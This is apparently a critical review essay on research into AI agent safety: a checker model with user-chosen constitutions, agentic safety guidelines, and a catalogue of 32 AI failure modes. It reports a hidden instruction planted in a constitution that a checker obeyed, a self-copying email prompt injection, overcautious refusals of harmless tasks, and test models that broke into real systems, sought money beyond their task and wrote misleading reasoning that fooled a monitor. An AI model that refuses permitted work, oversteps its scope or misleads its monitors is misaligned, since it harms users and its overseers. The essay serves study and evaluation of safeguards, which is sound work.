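The abstract gives the 100% figure for Claude Sonnet 4, but before tuning the system also refused about half of the harmless tasks. A checker that refused everything would also score 100%. The result after tuning is much more impressive because the Superego stopped most of the harmful tasks that Sonnet 4 would have accepted, while refusing no more harmless ones than Sonnet 4 did alone. Gemini never reached that result, and its 99.4% comes with a refusal rate on harmless tasks that would drive most users away.

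Even the good result is weaker evidence than it looks, because Watson and colleagues rewrote the floor after studying its mistakes on AgentHarm, then reported the improvement on the same benchmark. They say they added no rules aimed at particular test prompts, and the changes they describe are general, but only new tasks could show how much of the gain carries over. They also argue that many refusals of "harmless" tasks were wise. In a sample of 19 refusals from an intermediate version, they judged 11 appropriate, 3 debatable and 5 mistaken. Some of their examples are persuasive, such as a request that looked like gift card fraud, but they were judging their own system.

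Every comparison is between an agent with a Superego and one without. The cheaper alternative of pasting the floor into the inner agent's own instructions was not tested, so nobody can tell how much of the benefit comes from the second model and how much from the text.

The largest gap is in the evidence for personalisation, the idea in the paper's title. Every benchmark run used the universal floor alone, so none of the figures measures the effect of a constitution that a user chose or of turning the dial. Watson and colleagues describe a suitable experiment, in which a shopping agent buys groceries for someone with a severe nut allergy, but report no results from it. They have good evidence that a second model with written safety rules can stop harmful requests, but only a working demonstration of personalisation.

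### When chosen values collide

The published procedure handles some conflicts badly. A Jewish vegan might set both a vegan constitution and one for Jewish law to 5, then ask the agent to buy tefillin, small prayer boxes that must be leather under Jewish law. Leather tefillin would violate the vegan constitution, and synthetic ones would violate the Jewish one. Because the procedure checks for level 5 violations before it checks for conflicting guidance, it would block both purchases and never reach the step where it asks the user. Elsewhere in the paper, Watson and colleagues say that the system might pause and ask when constitutions conflict. That is sensible, and the procedure would allow it if it checked for conflicts first.

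They also sketch a way to weigh rules against each other. Each constitution would have a weight and each violation a severity, and the agent would pick the plan with the lowest total of weight times severity. A slight breach (severity 1) of a constitution with weight 5 would score 5, so the agent would prefer it to a serious breach (severity 4) of one with weight 2, which would score 8. This suits a dislike of aubergines better than a religious ban on pork, since a believer does not think that enough convenience elsewhere can justify an exception. A threshold between minor and major violations is meant to help, but someone still has to score the severity, and the scheme has not been built.

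Adding constitutions causes problems even when they agree. When the team loaded 28 of them to plan a picnic, the inner agent used only a few and justified its choices by citing "Rawlsian" and "Trauma-Aware" constitutions that did not exist. A user reading this explanation would have thought the system unusually conscientious. Watson and colleagues suggest limiting how many constitutions can be active at once. That seems right, but it also limits how much of a person's outlook the system can represent.

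The marketplace creates a security problem because a constitution can contain hidden instructions. As a test, the team hid one telling the Superego to override requests on a certain topic and have the inner agent write a poem about trees. The Superego obeyed at first, then began to refuse after repeated attempts, which Watson and colleagues describe as "intuitive suspicion". The initial success is more worrying, because an attacker who publishes a popular constitution might need only one purchase or one forwarded email. Watson and colleagues propose user ratings and flags, but a rating from someone who wanted vegan recipes is weak evidence about the rest of the file.

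### Other people, and the checker's own blind spots

The agent's settings often affect people who didn't choose them. In Watson's example of the mosque picnic, the guests would object to ham, but the concierge can respect their values only if the organiser thinks to select them. A parent could choose a constitution that makes a teenager's assistant withhold facts the teenager needs. The floor is meant to prevent serious harm, and Watson and colleagues acknowledge that an AI faithful to one person might amplify that person's worst impulses. But much unfairness is neither violent nor illegal, and a floor strict enough to forbid all of it would leave users little to choose.

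One change that cut needless refusals shows the same tension. The team told the Superego to assume that anyone with access to an account is authorised to use it. This is true of most people who ask an agent to send an email, but not of a thief with a stolen phone or a controlling partner who knows the password.

Users' values also change. Kanwal and Tran argue in *Constructive Alignment* that preferences form partly through interaction with technology, so it is a mistake for a system to treat them as fixed targets. An agent that shows a user only what fits last year's settings could make those settings harder to outgrow. Occasionally prompting the user to review them would be a simple precaution.

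The checker might also share the agent's weaknesses. Suppose an agent would accept 20 out of 100 harmful requests and a checker would miss 10 out of 100. About two requests get through if their mistakes are unrelated, but ten get through if the checker misses only requests that also fool the agent. Two language models that learned from similar text may well fail on similar requests, so testing the checker alone can overstate how much it helps. Watson and colleagues warn that an agent could outmanoeuvre a much weaker Superego, and that it might hide its intentions from the Superego. A stronger checker would help with the first problem but would cost more to run on every step.

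### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic also uses a constitution, but as part of training. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that the company intends its Claude models to have. An earlier version was a list of separate principles. The new one mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways and keeps firm rules for some high-stakes cases, according to Anthropic's announcement, *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026). Anthropic hopes that a model that has learned the reasons will cope with situations the rules don't cover.

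A Superego user can read a rule's exact wording and change it in a minute. Changing what a model has learned takes more training, and the model may not have learned quite what the document was meant to teach. But the Superego doesn't change the inner agent's goals, so whatever values the agent already has are the only safeguard against anything the checker misses. The two approaches can work together, and in effect they did in the AgentHarm tests, because Anthropic had already trained Claude Sonnet 4 to refuse many harmful tasks.

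They differ more over who decides. Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *The Moral Education of an Alien Mind* that Anthropic's document, which runs to more than 20,000 words, ranks the company first, then the businesses that deploy Claude, then users. The think tank LawAI observes that employees of AI companies write most such documents, and that the US government has taken a keen interest in the values they contain. Watson's proposal would give users a larger say, which is the best political argument for it, though they would still choose only above the floor that Watson and colleagues wrote.

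## Safety guidelines for AI agents and a catalogue of their failures

The universal floor in the Superego agent draws on safety guidelines that Watson had already developed with a group of volunteers. Watson chaired the group, and the systems engineer Ali Hessami, who also edited the CertifAIEd transparency criteria, designed its process. The 25 experts met for 26 sessions of about 90 minutes each. They circulated an early outline, the Agentic AI Safety Experts Focus Group's *Safer Agentic AI Foundations* (2024), in May 2024. The project grew into a book, Watson and Hessami's *Safer Agentic AI*, whose website lists 17 regular contributors and 17 occasional ones. The group chose the word "safer" because it held that AI can be "safer and friendlier, but never safe and friendly per se".

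### How Weighted Factors Analysis works

The group used a method called Weighted Factors Analysis, which turns expert opinion into a checklist. The CertifAIEd criteria came from the same method. It has five steps:

1. The experts agree on an aim, in this case safer agentic AI.
2. They list its drivers and inhibitors. The 2024 draft has eight drivers, including security and value alignment, and seven inhibitors, including deception and competitive pressure.
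3. They break the factors down. Goal alignment, for example, has eight smaller drivers, such as the ability to correct an agent's goals, and four inhibitors, such as models that drift from their original function.
4. They weight the main factors by importance. Goal alignment came out as the strongest driver, and growth in the agents' own capabilities as the strongest inhibitor.
5. They turn each factor into duties, decide who must carry them out, and list the evidence an assessor should see.

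With this method, experts from different fields compare their concerns, including problems that no engineer can fix alone. A team that listed only technical safeguards would probably leave out competitive pressure, which can lead a firm to skip all of them.

The weights are harder to defend. They reflect the experts' opinions, not how often each factor has caused or prevented harm, and the scoring rules don't use them. The factors also overlap. Transparency is a main driver, but it also appears several times among the parts of goal alignment, so the weights don't show how much the group thought transparency mattered.

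### Goal alignment, from duty to evidence

As of May 2024, the group had worked out duties and evidence only for goal alignment, as a demonstration. Under its broad definition, an agent must pursue goals that fit "humane values" and the user's intention, break them down openly, and keep its instrumental goals under human control. The group derived four duties from this definition.

| Duty | Some of the evidence required |
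|---|---|
| Keep goals and sub-goals in line with human values and the user's intent | A mechanism that screens users' goals, and one that confirms with the user or another authority that the agent has the right intent |
| Identify and report instrumental goals, and halt where necessary | A written threshold for risky sub-goals, and a mechanism that stops the agent when a sub-goal crosses it |
| Open the reward policy (the rules for what training rewards) to audit before use | Records of the policy and of its link to the agent's goals |
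| Control threats that arise from the combined goals of many agents | Participation in any wider system for monitoring such threats |

Suppose a company tells an agent to halve its cloud computing bill. The agent decides to find idle machines, shut them down, and obtain administrator rights to do the same in other departments. Obtaining those rights is an instrumental goal. Under the second duty, the company should already have decided that seeking wider access counts as risky. The software would then pause the agent and ask a manager, who could look up the steps that led the agent to make the request. An assessor would check that the threshold, the pause and the records exist, then score the evidence on the same scale as the CertifAIEd scheme.

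This is a sensible design for a powerful agent, but all four duties are mandatory for every product and every kind of duty holder, as in the CertifAIEd annex. A small firm selling a calendar assistant would have to show how it helps to control threats from large numbers of agents. The evidence list also includes a mechanism for measuring alignment with humane intent, though nobody has a reliable one. The group itself warned, under value alignment, that a model may report the right values without holding them, and that outsiders may struggle to tell.

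Watson separates goal alignment from value alignment. In the picnic example, the biscuits missed the goal and the ham offended the guests' values. The cloud agent could fail in either way. If it moved the charges to another department's account, the bill would halve but the company would save nothing. If it deleted a dead colleague's messages to save money, it would achieve the goal, but many of the staff would find the deletion callous. The distinction is useful because a clearer instruction prevents the first failure, while preventing the second requires some knowledge of people who never instructed the agent.

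Watson and Hessami write in *Preparing for a New Wave of Agentic AI* that both kinds of alignment aim to make systems "do what we want of them, not simply what we tell them". They advise users to explain what they want, why they want it, and how the agent should and should not do it. They admit that this is difficult even for experts, and that ordinary people will have to do it.

However, the 2024 draft does not clearly separate goal alignment from value alignment. Its first duty under goal alignment requires goals to meet the value alignment criteria as well, so an agent with poor values would fail on both. This leaves it unclear what the group meant by ranking goal alignment higher.

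### The group's link to IEEE, and the 2026 book

The guidelines are not an IEEE standard, so a firm that follows them cannot claim to comply with an IEEE standard on agents. Watson and Hessami's website lists Watson as chair of IEEE's Agentic AI Expert Focus Group, but the 2024 draft does not mention IEEE, and they have described the group behind it as "grassroots". The group promised to release the guidelines under a Creative Commons licence, which would let anyone use them for free. In September 2025, IEEE approved a separate project to write a formal standard, the *Standard for Framework and Technical Requirements of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, under a working group chaired by Xiaojia Song.

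In 2026, Kogan Page published Watson and Hessami's *Safer Agentic AI*, which adapts the work for senior managers. Goal alignment and value alignment still have separate chapters. The framework now has a ninth driver, responsible governance, which covers accountability, compliance and oversight. The 2024 draft had spread these across other drivers. For example, it put the rule that every system needs a legally responsible owner under "context". The book also has new chapters on working alongside agents, conflict between agents, sustainability and strategy for superintelligence.

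The advice has also become more practical than a demand for humane intent. In Kogan Page's *A Blueprint for Safe Agentic AI Adoption*, Watson and Hessami tell managers to write down what an agent must never do, grant it only the permissions it needs, and start with low-risk tasks. They also suggest testing whether the agent could follow its instructions literally and still defeat their purpose.

The same article claims that "the practices are proven". The claim is reasonable for limiting permissions, a long-established rule in computer security, but not for the framework as a whole. In 2024 the group adopted a uniform scoring scale because it had too little field experience to design better ones. A fair test would compare agents whose makers followed the guidelines with similar agents whose makers did not, but Watson and Hessami have not reported one.

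### Would the duties have caught a real failure?

In September 2026, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about four cases in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests. Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to break into a practice machine and retrieve hidden information. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. The models worked for 10 to 34 hours at a time without anyone intervening.

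The first duty, on the user's intent, would have helped, because none of the prompts specified which systems the models were allowed to attack, and an assessor who read them could have noticed the omission. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), a clear statement of scope would probably have kept the models off the internet. One of them, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise because it shared the fictional target's name. When Anthropic reran parts of the test with clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often.

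The second duty, on instrumental goals, applies most directly to Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. It needed an email account to do this, and at one point it looked for money to pay for a phone number so that it could open the account. Under the guidelines, developers should flag sub-goals like this search for money. A rule that stopped the agent at that point could have prevented the upload.

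But such a rule works only if its enforcement doesn't depend on the agent's own account of events. Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence that it was not. Anthropic later tested several monitors on the incident. One that reads a model's reasoning would have missed it, because it accepted Mythos 5's claim that the environment was simulated. Live monitors that block dangerous behaviour did catch it. The guidelines require a record of how an agent arrives at its sub-goals, but the extensive reasoning that Mythos 5 wrote down was misleading.

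The third duty is to audit the reward policy, but an audit might have found nothing. Anthropic searched Mythos 5's training for the source of its biased reasoning and could not identify a single cause. The fourth duty did not apply because each run involved only one agent.

The open connection falls under security, where the 2024 draft lists sandboxing, or shutting a system off from networks it should not reach. Paperwork would have been useless or misleading here, because Anthropic and the partner that built the tests had misunderstood each other about internet access, and a network diagram might have recorded the same mistake. Someone had to try the connection to find the error. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. That doesn't show that the group was wrong to put goal alignment first, because a shopping agent has to use the internet, so its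 makers can't rely on isolation.

Anthropic's audits before release did not reveal misalignment this severe, partly because no earlier exercise had combined mixed signals about what was real with a task that had no permitted solution. Anthropic has since built a simulation that combines them, in which Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is unsure how well these rates predict behaviour outside a simulation, but they would be more useful to an assessor than proof that a safety mechanism exists. The evidence list for goal alignment includes the mechanism but sets no limit on how often the agent may misbehave.

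### Thirty-two disorders

In its July report, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to misalignment. In its September report, it also blamed biased reasoning and recklessness. Watson and Hessami's *Psychopathia Machinalis* (2025) offers a vocabulary for such diagnoses. It names 32 ways AI systems can go wrong, by analogy with psychiatric disorders, and gives each a supposed cause, a level of risk and possible remedies.

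The conditions fall on seven axes. The epistemic axis concerns what a system knows, the cognitive axis concerns how it reasons, and the alignment axis concerns how its behaviour departs from what people intend. The ontological axis covers a system's picture of itself, and the tool and interface axis covers how it interacts with the outside world. The "memetic" axis covers harmful ideas that a system absorbs or passes on. The last axis, "revaluation", covers cases where a system reinterprets or discards its original values.

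Falsified Introspection is an epistemic condition in which a model misreports how it reached an answer. Watson and Hessami suggest that it arises when training rewards explanations for looking good. Winikoff and colleagues found the same weakness in IEEE 7001, which has no check that an explanation is true.

A model with Hypertrophic Superego Syndrome is so cautious that it refuses harmless requests, supposedly because its training punished risk too severely or its rules are too strict. The Superego agent also refused at least half of the harmless tasks in its first tests, and its makers reduced the problem by rewriting its rules. If training had been the cause, they would have needed to retrain the model. The name describes the symptom well but does not identify the cause, so an engineer cannot use it to choose a remedy.

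Contagious Misalignment Syndrome is the spread of bad behaviour from one agent to another. In one experiment, for example, researchers wrote a prompt that copied itself between AI email assistants and extracted data along the way. Of the conditions in the catalogue, this one best justifies a medical name, because engineers would want to respond as doctors do to an infectious disease, by isolating infected agents and tracing their contacts.

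Naming failures by symptom is practical because users and auditors can see when a chatbot has started to refuse everything, and a shared name would help them find similar cases. Most lists of attacks on AI instead sort them by what the attacker did, which a user or auditor may not know. Watson and Hessami also hope the names will lead to treatments. Their counterpart to cognitive behavioural therapy, for instance, is to spot contradictions in a model's written reasoning and train the model on corrected versions. Engineers can do that without the analogy to therapy, and the paper does not test whether the analogy leads to better treatments.

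The catalogue is least convincing about the most alarming failures. Übermenschal Ascendancy, in which an AI discards human constraints and invents new values, is one of two conditions with a critical risk rating. The example is an agent that was researching taxes, decided to report its findings to the tax authorities, and tried to do so through outdated software connections. That agent overstepped its task, but people already value reporting suspected tax abuse, so the example doesn't show an AI inventing new values.

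The later Anthropic incidents also fit the list poorly. Transliminal Simulation Leakage means mistaking fiction for reality, but Mythos 5 made the opposite mistake. Goal-Genesis Delirium means pursuing invented goals, but Anthropic found no sign that the models had any goal beyond the exercise they had been given. Falsified Introspection is the closest match, because Anthropic found weak evidence that what Mythos 5 wrote did not always match its internal state. Watson and Hessami expected to add conditions as AI changed, so a gap does not count against the list. But they had also hoped that the analogy would help people anticipate new failures, and it did not lead them to this one.

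### What the pilot measured

Watson and Hessami tested the catalogue on 12 professional colleagues, of whom three called themselves experts in AI, six adept and three novices. Each read 20 short descriptions of real incidents and chose the best of three diagnoses for every one. On average, they chose the most common answer 83.8% of the time. Watson and Hessami reported Cohen's kappa for only one of the three possible pairs of experts. This measure of agreement allows for chance, with 0 as the chance level and 1 as perfect agreement. The pair scored 0.70, which a common rule of thumb counts as substantial agreement.

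The 83.8% is less impressive than it sounds, because the most common answer is identified only after everyone has voted. If 12 people picked among three options at random, each option would get four votes on average, but the most popular one would average 5.73, or about 48%. The colleagues got about 69% of the way from that level to full agreement, so they were clearly not guessing.

The colleagues may not have needed the catalogue, though, because many descriptions made the answer obvious. In one, a chatbot was "expressing fear of deletion", and the matching option read "Expresses fear of being shut down or deleted". In another, researchers concluded that a model "lies about its own reasoning", and one option used almost the same words. A careful reader who knew nothing about AI could match these. They also chose from a shortlist of three, while an auditor examining a misbehaving system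 would have to choose from all 32 conditions.

The colleagues also could not answer "none of these", which was the right answer in several cases. Watson and Hessami define a synthetic pathology as a persistent pattern that goes beyond "isolated errors or simple bugs". Yet one description was of a caching fault that showed ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations, another was of the faulty trading code that cost Knight Capital $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012, and a third was of a sorting routine that gave the wrong output for certain numbers. The catalogue has the same problem, since it attributes one of its own conditions, Cross-Session Context Shunting, to an "implementation bug". The colleagues also had to choose a disorder for a description of an engineer founding a church to worship AI, which involved no malfunction.

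Watson and Hessami anticipate part of this criticism. They call the psychiatric analogy a tool, not a claim that machines suffer or are conscious, and they describe the pilot as small and preliminary. They accept that the categories overlap and may need merging, and that the framework needs extensive testing. These are fair replies to anyone who takes the names literally or expects a finished manual. But two people are far too few to support the paper's statement that the kappa score shows the scheme to be "robust".

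The catalogue soon reached a general audience through Live Science's *There are 32 different ways AI can go rogue, scientists say*, but nobody appears to have published an independent repeat of the pilot. A better study would use fresh incidents, describe them without the catalogue's vocabulary, and include "ordinary bug" as a possible answer. It could also give the catalogue to half of a group of engineers and test whether they repaired faulty systems faster than the other half.
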